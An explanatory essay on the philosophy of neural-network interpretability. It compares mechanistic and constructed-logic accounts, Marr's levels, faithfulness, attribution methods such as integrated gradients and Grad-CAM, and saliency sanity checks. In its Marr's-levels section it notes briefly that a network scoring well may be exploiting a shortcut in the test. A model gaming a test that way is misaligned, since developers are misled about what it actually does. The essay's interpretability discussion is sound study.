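# What an explanation of a neural network is: an internal mechanism, a constructed logic, or both

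## What do "mechanism" and "constructed logic" mean for a neural network?

An explanation of a neural network is an account of why the network produces the outputs it does. Engineers want explanations to help them find faults, doctors and auditors want to know whether to rely on a result, and a person turned down by a bank wants to know why. Researchers have many methods for producing explanations, but they disagree about what those methods produce. Some say they have found a mechanism inside the network. Others say they have built a simplified logic that makes the network's behaviour understandable, and others say a good explanation is both. The disagreement depends on a few terms, mostly from the philosophy of science, and on a few facts about how networks compute.

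### A function in layers

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns input numbers into output numbers. Its basic element, the unit or artificial neuron, multiplies each number it receives by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the products and, in the simplest case, sends on a signal only if the sum exceeds a threshold. With inputs 2 and 3 and weights 0.5 and −1, the sum is −2, so a unit with a threshold of zero sends no signal. Units sit in layers, and the outputs of one layer, called its activations, are the inputs of the next. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, gives the example of a network that labels pictures "cat" or "non-cat". Its input layer holds values for the pixels, its output layer has one unit for each label, and the hidden layers lie between them. A training procedure, not a person, sets the weights by adjusting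 them whenever the network's output for a training example is wrong. After training, the weights stay fixed while the activations change with each input.

The language models behind ChatGPT and Claude use a layered design called the transformer, in which each layer adds to a running total. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the total after layer k, leaving out some rescaling steps, as

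hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + (attention output of layer k) + (MLP output of layer k).

Here h is a long list of numbers for each position in the text. Attention modules carry information from one position to another, and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) blocks transform the information at each position separately. The final total is the encoded input plus everything the layers have added, so a researcher can separate the sum and examine what each component contributed.

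A researcher can read every weight in a neural network, repeat a computation exactly, or change one activation partway through and see how the output changes. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares the researcher to a physicist who could see and move every atom at will. Yet the network as a whole remains hard to understand. Fleisher observes that its programmers know how the units work, how they connect and which training algorithm set the weights, but in some sense do not know why the system does what it does. One reason is size, since some networks have hundreds of billions of connections. It is also often unclear what a given unit or layer contributes to tracking properties of the world. Even a complete list of the tracked properties might not help much, because many of them would probably look arbitrary to a person.

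Suppose a bank's network refuses a loan and the applicant asks why. One correct reply would list every multiplication and addition that led to the refusal. The list wouldn't help the applicant, but Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, would still count it as an explanation. In their view, added complexity makes an explanation harder to understand but no less an explanation, and people who ask for something clearer are really asking for interpretation, which means turning one explanation into a more understandable one. Much of the literature uses "explanation" more narrowly, for something a person can follow.

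### What gets explained, and by what

Erasmus and colleagues also use the old distinction between the explanandum (what someone wants explained) and the explanans (what explains it). For the bank's network, the explanandum might be this one refusal, the network's habit of refusing self-employed applicants, or its whole way of deciding. An explanation that works for one can fail for another, since low income may have decided this case but played little part in most others. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) uses the standard terms "local" for an explanation of a single prediction and "global" for an account of the model's overall behaviour. The explanans could be a single neuron, a pattern across thousands of neurons, or a set of connected components. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) advises researchers to treat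 the choice of explanans as a hypothesis that evidence can overturn.

Explainable AI (XAI) research tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. Some of it aims at models simple enough to read directly, such as short decision trees. Much of the rest is post hoc, meaning that it explains a network that has already been trained, often by using a simpler model, called a surrogate model, to answer questions about the network. The audience for these explanations varies. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes explanations for non-specialists from explanations for theorists, who test hypotheses and refine theories much as other scientists do.

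They place mechanistic interpretability on the theorists' side. This branch of XAI looks for the internal parts and operations by which a trained network produces its behaviour. Barez and colleagues require such work to examine the network's internals and to support causal claims by intervention, which means deliberately changing an internal value to see what follows. A feature is a property that a network represents, such as the presence of a curve in an image, and researchers usually identify it with a neuron or with a direction in the space of activations. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that, according to the researcher, carries out one task. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define mechanistic interpretability as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. The argument is roughly about how much of the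 result comes from the network and how much from the translator.

### Mechanism

The definition of a mechanism that Kowalska and Kwaśnicka apply to networks comes from the philosophy of biology. In *Explanation*, Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2005) define a mechanism as a structure that performs a function through its parts, their operations and their organisation. In a mechanical clock, the parts are a spring, toothed wheels and hands. The operations are the unwinding of the spring and the turning of one wheel by another. The organisation is which wheels mesh with which, and in what ratio. The wheels between the two hands reduce the speed twelvefold, so the hour hand moves on by one hour for each full turn of the minute hand. The same parts lying loose in a drawer would not be a mechanism, because they would lack this organisation. Bechtel and Abrahamsen's own example, the heart, also depends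 on timing, since its chambers must contract in the right order for the valves to send blood the right way.

Which parts belong to a mechanism depends on the phenomenon under study. A clock's striking hammer is part of the mechanism for chiming but not of the mechanism for moving the hands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) collects the stricter and looser definitions that philosophers have proposed. One early definition required parts that a person could take out and study separately. The minimal definition, now broadly adopted, requires only parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for the phenomenon.

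In the minimal sense, a network's mechanism is all of its units and weights together, and nobody disputes that it has one. The stronger, contested claim is that some smaller or coarser organisation, one that a person could understand, produces the network's behaviour. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) breaks this belief into working assumptions: that activations encode the variables of a computation, that successive layers combine these variables in structured circuits, and that the circuits implement algorithms which people can describe at some level.

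A standard candidate for a mechanism is the induction circuit, in which two attention heads (the separate units of an attention module) together continue a repeated pattern. Suppose a text contains "Ada Lovelace" and, some lines later, "Ada" again. The earlier head has already stored, at the position of "Lovelace", the information that the previous word was "Ada". At the second "Ada", the later head uses this information to locate "Lovelace" and raises its probability as the next word. The heads are the parts, copying and matching are the operations, and the organisation is that the later head uses the earlier head's output.

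A description like this is a model of a mechanism, which Bechtel and Abrahamsen distinguish from the mechanism itself. A heart pumps blood, but people produce the explanation of how it does so, using diagrams, words, equations and simulations. Mechanisms were at work long before anyone described them, and a person can describe a mechanism that does not exist. Hu and colleagues similarly warn that researchers should not assume that whatever an interpretability tool finds in a network is a mechanism.

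### Constructed logic and idealisation

A constructed logic is a simplified line of reasoning that someone builds to make a network's behaviour intelligible, without claiming that the network carries it out. The grammar rule "use *an* before a vowel sound and *a* otherwise" is an everyday equivalent. It predicts what English speakers will say almost every time and makes their choices easy to follow, but a grammarian can state it without believing that speakers consult it, or anything like it, as they talk. Similarly, an analyst might sum up the bank's network as "it refuses applicants whose debts exceed 40 per cent of their income" and check the rule against thousands of decisions, without taking a position on what the network computes to reach them.

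Idealisation is a different idea, though the two often occur together. It means a deliberate falsehood or simplification in a model that helps people understand the model's target. For example, physics teachers ask students to imagine a block sliding down a frictionless plane, although no such plane exists. On a slope of 30 degrees, the idealised block accelerates at 4.9 metres per second squared. With a little friction (a coefficient of 0.1), it accelerates at about 4.1. The false assumption makes the result less accurate but shows plainly how acceleration depends on the slope. It fails on a rough enough surface, where the real block does not move at all. Fleisher gives the example of the ideal gas law, which treats gas molecules as if they did not interact, and argues that XAI models can misdescribe a network in a similarly useful way.

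An idealised model can still describe a real mechanism. A drawing of the clock that leaves out friction and wear is inaccurate in those respects, but it still shows correctly which wheel drives which. So simplifications in an explanation do not settle whether its maker has described a mechanism or constructed a logic. That depends on what the maker claims about the steps. In practice the two kinds of claim can be hard to separate. *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles* (2026) illustrates this with attribution graphs, diagrams that trace how features inside a language model lead to an output. Researchers test these graphs by intervening on the model, but they also group the features by hand into named "supernodes", and the graphs leave some of the model's computation unexplained.

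### Marr's three levels

David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, proposed in 1982 that a full understanding of any information-processing machine needs three levels of description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi carry them over to networks. The computational level states the goal: what the machine computes, and why that is the appropriate thing to compute. The algorithmic level gives the representations and the steps that take the machine from input to output. The implementation level covers the physical realisation of those steps. Consider adding 27 and 38. The goal is their sum. A child writes the numbers in decimal, adds the units, carries 1 and adds the tens, while a pocket calculator may use binary digits and a different procedure. Pencil marks implement one algorithm and transistors the other. (Marr's levels are three descriptions of the same machine and have nothing to do with a network's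 layers.)

For a neural network, the implementation is matrix multiplication on computer chips, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that essentially everything formal about it is already known. The goal is less certain. As Barez and colleagues point out, a network that scores well on a test may be exploiting a shortcut in the test, so its real task may differ from the one its developers had in mind. Still, people who disagree about explanation can often agree on the task and the arithmetic, and their disagreement is about the algorithm. When a researcher reports that a network "carries the one", they may disagree about whether that statement is true or false of the network itself, or is a helpful way of talking about many multiplications.

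### Two kinds of faithfulness

Two programs can produce the same result through different steps, so agreement about results and agreement about steps need separate names. For example, two programs can sort the list 3, 4, 2, 1 in different ways. One repeatedly finds the smallest number not yet in place and swaps it forward. The other takes each number in turn and inserts it in order among the numbers to its left.

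| | Swaps the smallest forward | Slots each number in |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3, 4, 2, 1 | 3, 4, 2, 1 |
| After step 1 | 1, 4, 2, 3 | 3, 4, 2, 1 |
| After step 2 | 1, 2, 4, 3 | 2, 3, 4, 1 |
| After step 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

Both programs return the same result for every list. Suppose a computer runs the slotting program and someone explains its behaviour by describing the swapping one. The explanation has perfect behavioural faithfulness, because its predicted outputs match the machine's. It lacks explanatory faithfulness, which is agreement between the steps of the explanation and the internal steps of the machine. This mismatch matters when someone interferes with the machine. For example, if they stop it after the second step, it holds 2, 3, 4, 1, but the explanation predicts 1, 2, 4, 3.

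Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who draw this contrast for networks, say an explanation has explanatory faithfulness over a given range of inputs to the extent that the intermediate values it implies closely match the network's activations at each layer. This definition is part of their larger theory that a trained network contains an implicit explanation of its own behaviour. The definition is demanding, because a rule in plain English implies no activations until someone specifies which numbers in the network its terms stand for. An explanation can also be faithful to the internal parts and still predict the wrong behaviour, as when a drawing of a clock shows the wheels correctly but ignores friction, and so predicts the wrong time for a clock that runs slow.

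### Three readings of an explanation

On the realist reading, an explanation succeeds by describing a mechanism that exists in the network whether or not anyone looks for it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold this view and judge an explanation by its explanatory faithfulness.

On the constructive reading, an explanation is a model that people make for a purpose and judge by how well it serves it. Fleisher's defence of idealised XAI models tends toward this view, and *Emergent, not Immanent* (2026) goes further, treating interpretation as something that emerges rather than something already in the model.

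On the combined reading, people construct the explanation, choosing its level of detail and vocabulary, but it must still fit the facts about the network. Williams and colleagues come close to this position. They doubt that a network has one true decomposition into parts, and they would judge each proposed decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention.

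## What do attribution methods assume an explanation is?

Attribution methods score how much each part of an input contributed to a network's output. For the bank's network, an attribution might give the applicant's income a score of −0.4 and their credit history a score of +0.1. For an image, the scores form a second picture, a saliency map, in which the highest-scoring pixels are brightest. (In this literature, "input features" are simply the numbers that enter the network, such as pixel values or incomes, and not the features that a network represents internally.)

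Different attribution methods can give different scores for the same output. In *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025) argue that such differences come from philosophical assumptions about whether an explanation exists before anyone looks for it and how much people can know about it.

### Four ways to score an input

The oldest of the four is the gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. There, the size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters. An image network is not linear, but close to any particular image x a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the network's score F:

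gradientᵢ(x) = ∂F(x)/∂xᵢ

A gradient of 3 for a pixel means that raising its value by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.03. Simonyan and colleagues used the absolute value of the gradient as the pixel's brightness in the map.

Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works with a late layer of an image network instead of the pixels. The units in such a layer form grids, and each grid records where a learned pattern occurs in the image. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each grid to get its weight, adds up the weighted grids and sets negative totals to zero. The result is a coarse heatmap, often only 14 by 14 squares.

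Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output score and works backwards, dividing each unit's "relevance" among the units that supplied its input. If a unit with a relevance of 5 received 6 from one unit and −1 from another, those units get relevances of 6 and −1, which still add up to 5. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, require the total to stay the same from layer to layer, but note that many ways of dividing it meet this requirement. They offer several rules and leave the choice among them open. Some of the rules let the user set the balance between positive and negative evidence.

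Integrated gradients needs a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, move in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and accumulate the gradients on the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

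### One function, two correct numbers

Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the difference between the gradient and their own method with a network that has a single input:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

This function rises with a slope of 1 until x = 1 and is flat after that, with f(0) = 0 and f(1) = f(2) = 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 averages the slope along the path from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average is ½ and the score is (2 − 0) × ½ = 1.

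The gradient's 0 and integrated gradients' 1 are correct answers to different questions. Sundararajan and colleagues regard the 0 as a defect because it violates sensitivity, one of their axioms. Sensitivity requires a non-zero attribution for a feature if it is the only difference between the input and the baseline and the outputs differ. Now let x be an applicant's income in tens of thousands and f(x) the bank's score. If an applicant on 20,000 asks whether a small rise would help, the answer is no, because the gradient is 0. If they ask why they scored better than someone with no income, income accounts for the whole difference of 1. If they are compared with someone on 10,000, integrated gradients also gives 0, because both applicants have the same score.

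Relevance propagation can assign x a relevance of either 0 or 1. In the most obvious network for this function, a hidden unit computes max(0, 1 − x) and the output unit subtracts the result from a constant 1. At x = 2 the hidden unit outputs 0, so Bach and colleagues' basic rule assigns the whole output to the constant and nothing to x. They also allow the user to redistribute the constant's share, in which case x gets 1 because it is the only input.

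With two inputs, people who agree on the baseline can still disagree about how much credit each input should get. For example, a function that returns the smaller of x₁ and x₂ rises from 0 to 1 between a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients assigns the full 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the straight path between those points. The Shapley method, which comes from economics, switches the inputs from their baseline values to their real values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the effects. Whichever input switches last produces the whole rise, so each gets ½. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one of these results is "somewhat subjective". They argued from further axioms that integrated gradients has a special status, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated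 Gradients Attribution Method*, report that other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give four new sets of axioms, each of which singles out integrated gradients within a class of methods. Such proofs give a reason to prefer integrated gradients only to people who accept the axioms.

Implementation invariance, one of the 2017 axioms, requires identical attributions for any two networks that give the same output for every input, however different they are inside. The gradient and integrated gradients both satisfy it. They would therefore give the same scores for two networks that reach the same results by different steps, as the two sorting programs do, so the scores cannot show which steps a network took. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not addressed "the logic employed by the network". They also built two networks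 that compute the same function and found that relevance propagation scored the same input differently in each, which violates the axiom and which they consider a fault. Someone looking for a mechanism would want scores that depend on a network's internals, though that dependence does not mean the scores describe the internals correctly.

### Mattioli and colleagues' four paradigms

For each method, Mattioli and colleagues ask whether an explanation of the network's behaviour exists independently of people (the ontological question) and how far people can come to know it (the epistemological question). They identify four combinations of answers, which they call paradigms, and place one of the four methods in each.

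| Method | Paradigm | Does an explanation exist? | How do people know it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Logical positivist | Yes, outside the human mind | Fully, by calculating it from the model |
| Grad-CAM | Contemporary realist | Yes, outside the human mind | Only from a standpoint, such as success at locating objects |
| Relevance propagation | Interpretivist | Only in the human mind | By building something that fits human understanding |
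| Integrated gradients | Postmodernist | Not by itself, only in relation to something else | By comparison with a reference, and by arguing for the method's general merits |

The logical positivist and contemporary realist paradigms are both versions of the realist reading, and the interpretivist paradigm is close to the constructive one. The postmodernist paradigm is harder to place. Mattioli and colleagues classify integrated gradients as postmodernist because it scores an input only relative to a baseline, but a fact can be relative without depending on anyone's mind. A hill's height is relative to sea level, and surveyors can still get it wrong. In the worked example, the score of 1 follows from the function and the two points, no matter who calculates it.

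The classification is meant to have practical consequences. Mattioli and colleagues warn that comparing methods across paradigms may be meaningless. They also hold that medical research, which assumes a reality outside the mind, needs methods compatible with that assumption. But they allow that researchers can validate a method for a field other than the one it came from.

### How well do the original papers fit?

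Mattioli and colleagues classified each method mostly by how the paper that introduced it describes and justifies it. They acknowledge that the boundaries between paradigms are not always clear, that a single paper can mix paradigms, and that later researchers may justify a method differently. The papers fit their places in the table even less well than these caveats suggest.

Grad-CAM counts as contemporary realist because Selvaraju and colleagues judged it by how well it locates objects. Simonyan and colleagues did much the same with the gradient, entering it in a 2013 object-localisation competition, where it had an error rate of 46.4 per cent against the winner's 29.9. They defined their map first and presented localisation as a use for it, so there is some basis for classifying the two methods differently. But Selvaraju and colleagues also tested their maps on human volunteers, which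 is interpretivist evidence, and compared them with the effect of covering patches of the image, which is evidence about the network.

Mattioli and colleagues rightly point out that Bach and colleagues stipulate what an explanation is, and that most of the original experiments on relevance propagation display the visual quality of the heatmaps. But Bach and colleagues also ran a test that does not depend on visual judgment. When they inverted the pixels with the highest relevance in images of handwritten digits, the network's score for the correct digit fell quickly. It fell much more slowly when they inverted pixels with relevance near zero. They also declined to check the maps against the outline of the digit, as a human observer might wish to, because blank pixels can be evidence too. For example, the gap at the top of a 4 distinguishes it from a 9. They would have had little reason to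 do any of this if they thought that explanations exist only in the mind.

Sundararajan and colleagues used integrated gradients, which compares an input with a baseline, to find a fault in a chemistry network. Several atoms in a molecule had identical scores although they were bonded to different atoms. The researchers then confirmed the fault without the baseline by examining the network's design, which did not fully combine the information about atoms with the information about pairs of atoms.

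### The formula or the claim?

Methods from different paradigms can produce the same numbers, which suggests that a method's mathematics does not fix its assumptions. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, note an earlier result that a common form of relevance propagation equals the gradient multiplied by the input in networks that use max(0, z) as their only non-linear step and add no constants. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero also equals this product, because the gradient in such a network does not change along the line from zero to the input.

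For example, let f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂), with an input of (3, 1) and an output of 5. The gradient is (2, −1), and multiplying it by the input gives (6, −1). Relevance propagation also divides the 5 into 6 and −1, and integrated gradients gives 2 × 3 = 6 and −1 × 1 = −1. An interpretivist method and a postmodernist method therefore give the same attributions, which a positivist could also get by multiplying the gradient by the input.

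Mattioli and colleagues class a related method, DeepLIFT, as postmodernist. DeepLIFT explains how an output differs from a reference output. When it is combined with another method, SHAP, which takes the reference values from the training data, they class the combination as realist. The type of calculation is the same, but the reason for choosing the reference is different.

So the assumptions seem to come mainly from the person who uses the scores. An engineer who reports that x₁ contributed 6 and x₂ contributed −1 is stating a fact about the arithmetic. An auditor who adds that this is *the* reason for the output assumes that there is only one. A designer who shows the scores to customers because customers find them helpful need not assume this. The formula still limits which claims can be true. A gradient of 0 does not support the claim that income played no part in a score, and no implementation-invariant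 method supports a claim about the network's internal steps.

### The weight-randomisation test

In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues ran a more basic test, which checked whether saliency maps reflect what a network has learned. If they do, the maps should change when the weights, which hold that learning, are replaced with random numbers. The team randomised the weights of several trained image classifiers layer by layer, starting at the output, which took 17 stages for the largest network, Inception v3. At each stage they compared the new maps with the originals, by eye and with measures such as rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels identically and near 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

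Randomizing the network's weights changed the gradient and Grad-CAM maps. Maps from guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. So did maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM by guided backpropagation. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomization, because the method multiplies by the input and so the picture shows through whatever the network does. But the rank correlation that included the scores' signs fell to about zero almost at once. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network, and its output closely resembled some of the saliency maps.

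They also shuffled the training labels, trained networks to memorise the shuffled labels, and compared the maps with those of properly trained networks. For networks trained on shuffled labels, guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. They argued that if an explanation of a diagnosis does not change after the network is trained on random diagnoses, it does not explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

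Mattioli and colleagues class guided backpropagation, like the gradient, as logical positivist, the category with the strongest realist assumptions. Yet on ordinary images, its maps hardly depend on what the network has learned. Maps that people find easier to interpret can have the same problem. In Selvaraju and colleagues' study, volunteers could tell which of two objects a map was meant to show in 61 per cent of cases with Guided Grad-CAM, against 44 per cent with guided backpropagation alone, but Guided Grad-CAM later failed the randomisation test.

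Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images had distorted the test. If a digit is the only thing in an image, a correct map highlights the digit, but a random network's map may highlight it too. The maps would then be similar because of the task, not because the method is faulty. Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from a random network's. In one, they joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from a chosen group. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both halves for the random one. Both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed the test. Yona and Greenfeld accept that an explanation should depend on the network, but they doubt that the test is demanding enough to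 rank methods. Their result disproves the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the weights altogether, but someone with a single ordinary photograph still cannot tell from the map whether the network has learned anything.

Other researchers have repeated and extended the test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods which leave the gradient unmodified respond to random weights, but that results depend on how the weights are randomised. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both tests to networks that locate objects as well as naming them. By the middle of the decade the test had become a routine check on new methods. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) uses it to show that a new method is sensitive to the weights, which is what the test can establish. *Disentangling Visual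 Transformers* (2025) goes further and concludes from a low similarity that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". This does not follow, because a program that fed the weights into a random-number generator and coloured the pixels accordingly would also pass the test.

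## Why think a network contains the mechanism that explains it?

Attribution scores can depend on a network's weights without describing what the network does with them. Anyone who wants to know the steps the network carries out has to look inside it, and some philosophers think people should do this in much the same way that biologists study cells and brains. These philosophers draw on the new mechanism, the philosophical school that Bechtel and Abrahamsen's definition of a mechanism comes from.

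Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that people should investigate a sufficiently complex network as they would an organism. Its programmers choose the number of layers and the training algorithm, but the internal organisation that produces its behaviour emerges during training, and usually nobody anticipates it. Rabiza (2026), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, takes the same position. Both recommend three strategies from the life sciences (decomposition, localisation and recomposition) and illustrate them with the same example, a group of neurons that detect curves.

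### Taking a curve detector apart

InceptionV1 is a network that classifies photographs. A team at OpenAI that included Nick Cammarata and Chris Olah studied how it detects curves, a task that involves about 50,000 of its weights.

Rabiza distinguishes functional decomposition, which divides a task into sub-tasks, from structural decomposition, which divides a system into parts. A functional decomposition of a clock might list storing energy, releasing it evenly and showing the time, while a structural one lists the spring, the wheels and the hands. For each neuron in the first five convolutional layers, the OpenAI team generated an image that activated it as strongly as possible. They used these images to label the neurons and sort them into families, such as detectors of lines, colour contrasts and curves.

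Localisation means assigning each sub-task to the part that performs it. The team traced the connections from the curve neurons back to the input and examined the weights. They found that simple edge detectors feed detectors of rough lines, which feed detectors of clearer lines and early curves, which feed the curve detectors. They also used artificial curves to test the rival hypothesis that the neurons respond only to a few particular curved objects. The results counted against it, because the neurons responded to a curve whatever its colour or fill.

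For the recomposition, one member of the team set the weights of a blank network by hand, following the description. Given the same images, the handmade curve detectors responded much as the trained ones did. Kästner and Crook regard this as a severe test, one that a false hypothesis would probably have failed.

Similar responses alone would show only behavioural faithfulness. The handmade network is better evidence because it copies an organisation that the team had already traced in the original weights, and it shows that this organisation is enough to produce the responses. But Rabiza points out that the study explained only ten neurons, in the fifth layer of a network with 22 layers and at least five million parameters. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) also finds the strongest evidence in narrowly defined cases, such as the induction circuit and a circuit that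 selects which of two names should complete a sentence.

### The argument from safety

Kästner and Crook describe most XAI research as a divide-and-conquer strategy, in which researchers develop many methods and match each to an audience and a situation. One method fits a simple linear model to a single decision, and another identifies what a rejected applicant would have had to change to be accepted. These methods are often enough to answer the questions they were built for, but Kästner and Crook think the combined answers don't explain how the whole system works.

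Kästner and Crook use the example of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with text. If someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests would not have predicted this. A saliency map could highlight the label, but it would not show why CLIP relied on the label instead of the fruit. Researchers found the explanation by looking inside the model, where some neurons respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Kästner and Crook then imagine an airport weapons scanner with a similar weakness. Nobody can test such a scanner on every possible image, so they think its operators need to know how its parts work together. They also cite Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to understand their capacities and limitations and to be able to intervene.

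The CLIP case supports a weaker conclusion than the one Kästner and Crook draw. Knowledge of one group of neurons was enough to explain the mistake, without an account of the whole model. They accept that fairly abstract descriptions may sometimes be sufficient. Even if safety does require an understandable account of the whole organisation, that requirement is not evidence that such an account exists. Kästner and Crook treat how far a network can be decomposed as an empirical question that only serious attempts can settle.

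### Can a mathematical object be a mechanism?

Strict mechanists have a different objection, which Rabiza tries to answer. They require a mechanistic explanation to specify every relevant part and operation, including the physical ones. But a network is a mathematical specification, and the computer that runs it usually has no separate physical part for each neuron, only chips that multiply matrices.

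Rabiza replies that an account of a network can be a "mechanism sketch", which deliberately leaves out physical details that make no difference to the question. He also appeals to the Turing machine, an imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. We can see that its tape and reading device have functions, and that their organisation explains what it computes, without building one.

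This reply works for units and connections, which are parts of the network by design. It does not show that circuits are genuine parts, because researchers draw the boundaries of circuits after training. Rabiza concedes that large networks may resemble non-decomposable systems, in which each component's behaviour depends heavily on many others. For such systems, he suggests studying the overall pattern of connections instead of separate parts.

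### An explanation that is already there

So far the case for realism rests on an analogy with biology and a few successful examples. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer a general reason to expect a mechanism in any network that generalises, meaning it does well on data it has not seen.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's argument starts from compression. Suppose someone records the position of a pendulum ten times a second for an hour. The result is a list of 36,000 numbers, but an equation and a starting position are enough to reproduce it. They say the pendulum has structure, by which they mean compressibility. A list of random numbers has no structure, because nothing much shorter than the list will reproduce it. Explanations also compress what they describe, but compression alone isn't enough to explain something. A zip file, for example, is shorter than the original document but no easier to understand.

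The natural world has structure, and training data inherit some of it. A network can generalise only to the extent that it captures this structure. If it is trained on randomised data, it can memorise them but has nothing general to learn. As a network learns to generalise, it develops internal structure, consisting of representations and computations that use them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the ideal account of a network's behaviour in terms of this structure its "ur-explanation", from the German prefix meaning "original". The researcher's task is to extract it. They acknowledge that it won't always be elegant, since some networks have memorised answers or rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb.

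A faithful explanation has to match the ur-explanation, and the layer-by-layer comparison with activations specifies what counts as a match. Others use "faithful" differently. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the example of counting an explanation as faithful if removing what it cites lowers the model's score. Ayonrinde and Jaburi ask for more than that, because they want explanations precise enough to run as a program, with stages that a researcher can locate in the network.

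They also set four conditions that an explanation must meet to count as mechanistic interpretability. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) summarise them in *Evaluating Explanations*, a companion paper.

| Condition | What it requires | An explanation that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Model-level | It concerns the network itself, not the software around it | "The chatbot repeats itself because its settings always choose the likeliest word" |
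| Ontic | It refers to things that really exist | "The pen fell because the aether pushed a bottle into it" |
| Causal-mechanistic | It gives a chain of causes without gaps | "The rod expanded because all metals expand when heated" |
| Falsifiable | It makes predictions that could turn out wrong | "The network responds in whatever way suits the input" |

In the rod example, the general law is true, but a causal-mechanistic explanation would add that heat makes the atoms vibrate more, which increases the average distance between them. The ontic condition commits Ayonrinde and Jaburi to realism and is the hardest to check. They compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit before they could find them. They admit that there may be no direct test of whether a feature is real.

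### Is there only one ur-explanation?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that the ur-explanation is unique. Their argument, given in an appendix, adapts the "no miracles" argument, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam used to defend realism about science. According to this argument, scientific theories make accurate new predictions, which would be a miracle if the theories were far from the truth. So the theories are probably close to the truth, and the things they mention probably exist.

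Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this reasoning twice. First, networks also make accurate new predictions, which would be miraculous if their representations and computations did not roughly correspond to things and laws in the world. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that the network contains something to explain. Second, suppose a researcher's explanation predicts the relevant information in the activations at every layer, and interventions confirm that those activations are representations. They argue that it would be another miracle if such explanations routinely failed to match the ur-explanation.

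The claim of uniqueness appears only in one sentence of the appendix's closing summary, and no step of the argument leads to it. The "no miracles" argument could not easily supply that step, because it gives a reason to believe a successful explanation and so supports two equally successful explanations equally. The companion paper opens with a case in which two teams proposed inconsistent mechanisms for what appeared to be the same model.

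Compressibility also does not show that there is only one short description. Suppose the pendulum takes two seconds to swing out and back. A network could predict its position with the equation, or it could store the 20 positions of one full swing and repeat them. Both methods compress the 36,000 numbers and predict tomorrow's positions as well as today's. So the structure in the data shows that some short description exists, but not which one the network uses. A realist can accept this and say that researchers should look inside the network for the stored table.

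Looking inside a network does not always show which explanation is right. Suppose two units in the bank's network hold an applicant's income and savings, in tens of thousands, and a unit in the next layer adds them. For an applicant with an income of 3 and savings of 1, the sum is 4. One explanation is that the network stores income and savings and then adds them. Another is that it stores the total (4) and the gap between the two (2), each spread across both units, and that the next unit extracts the total. The second explanation also implies the right activations, since the income unit would hold (4 + 2) ÷ 2 = 3 and the savings unit (4 − 2) ÷ 2 = 1. Both explanations match every activation for every applicant, so both get a perfect score in a layer-by-layer comparison.

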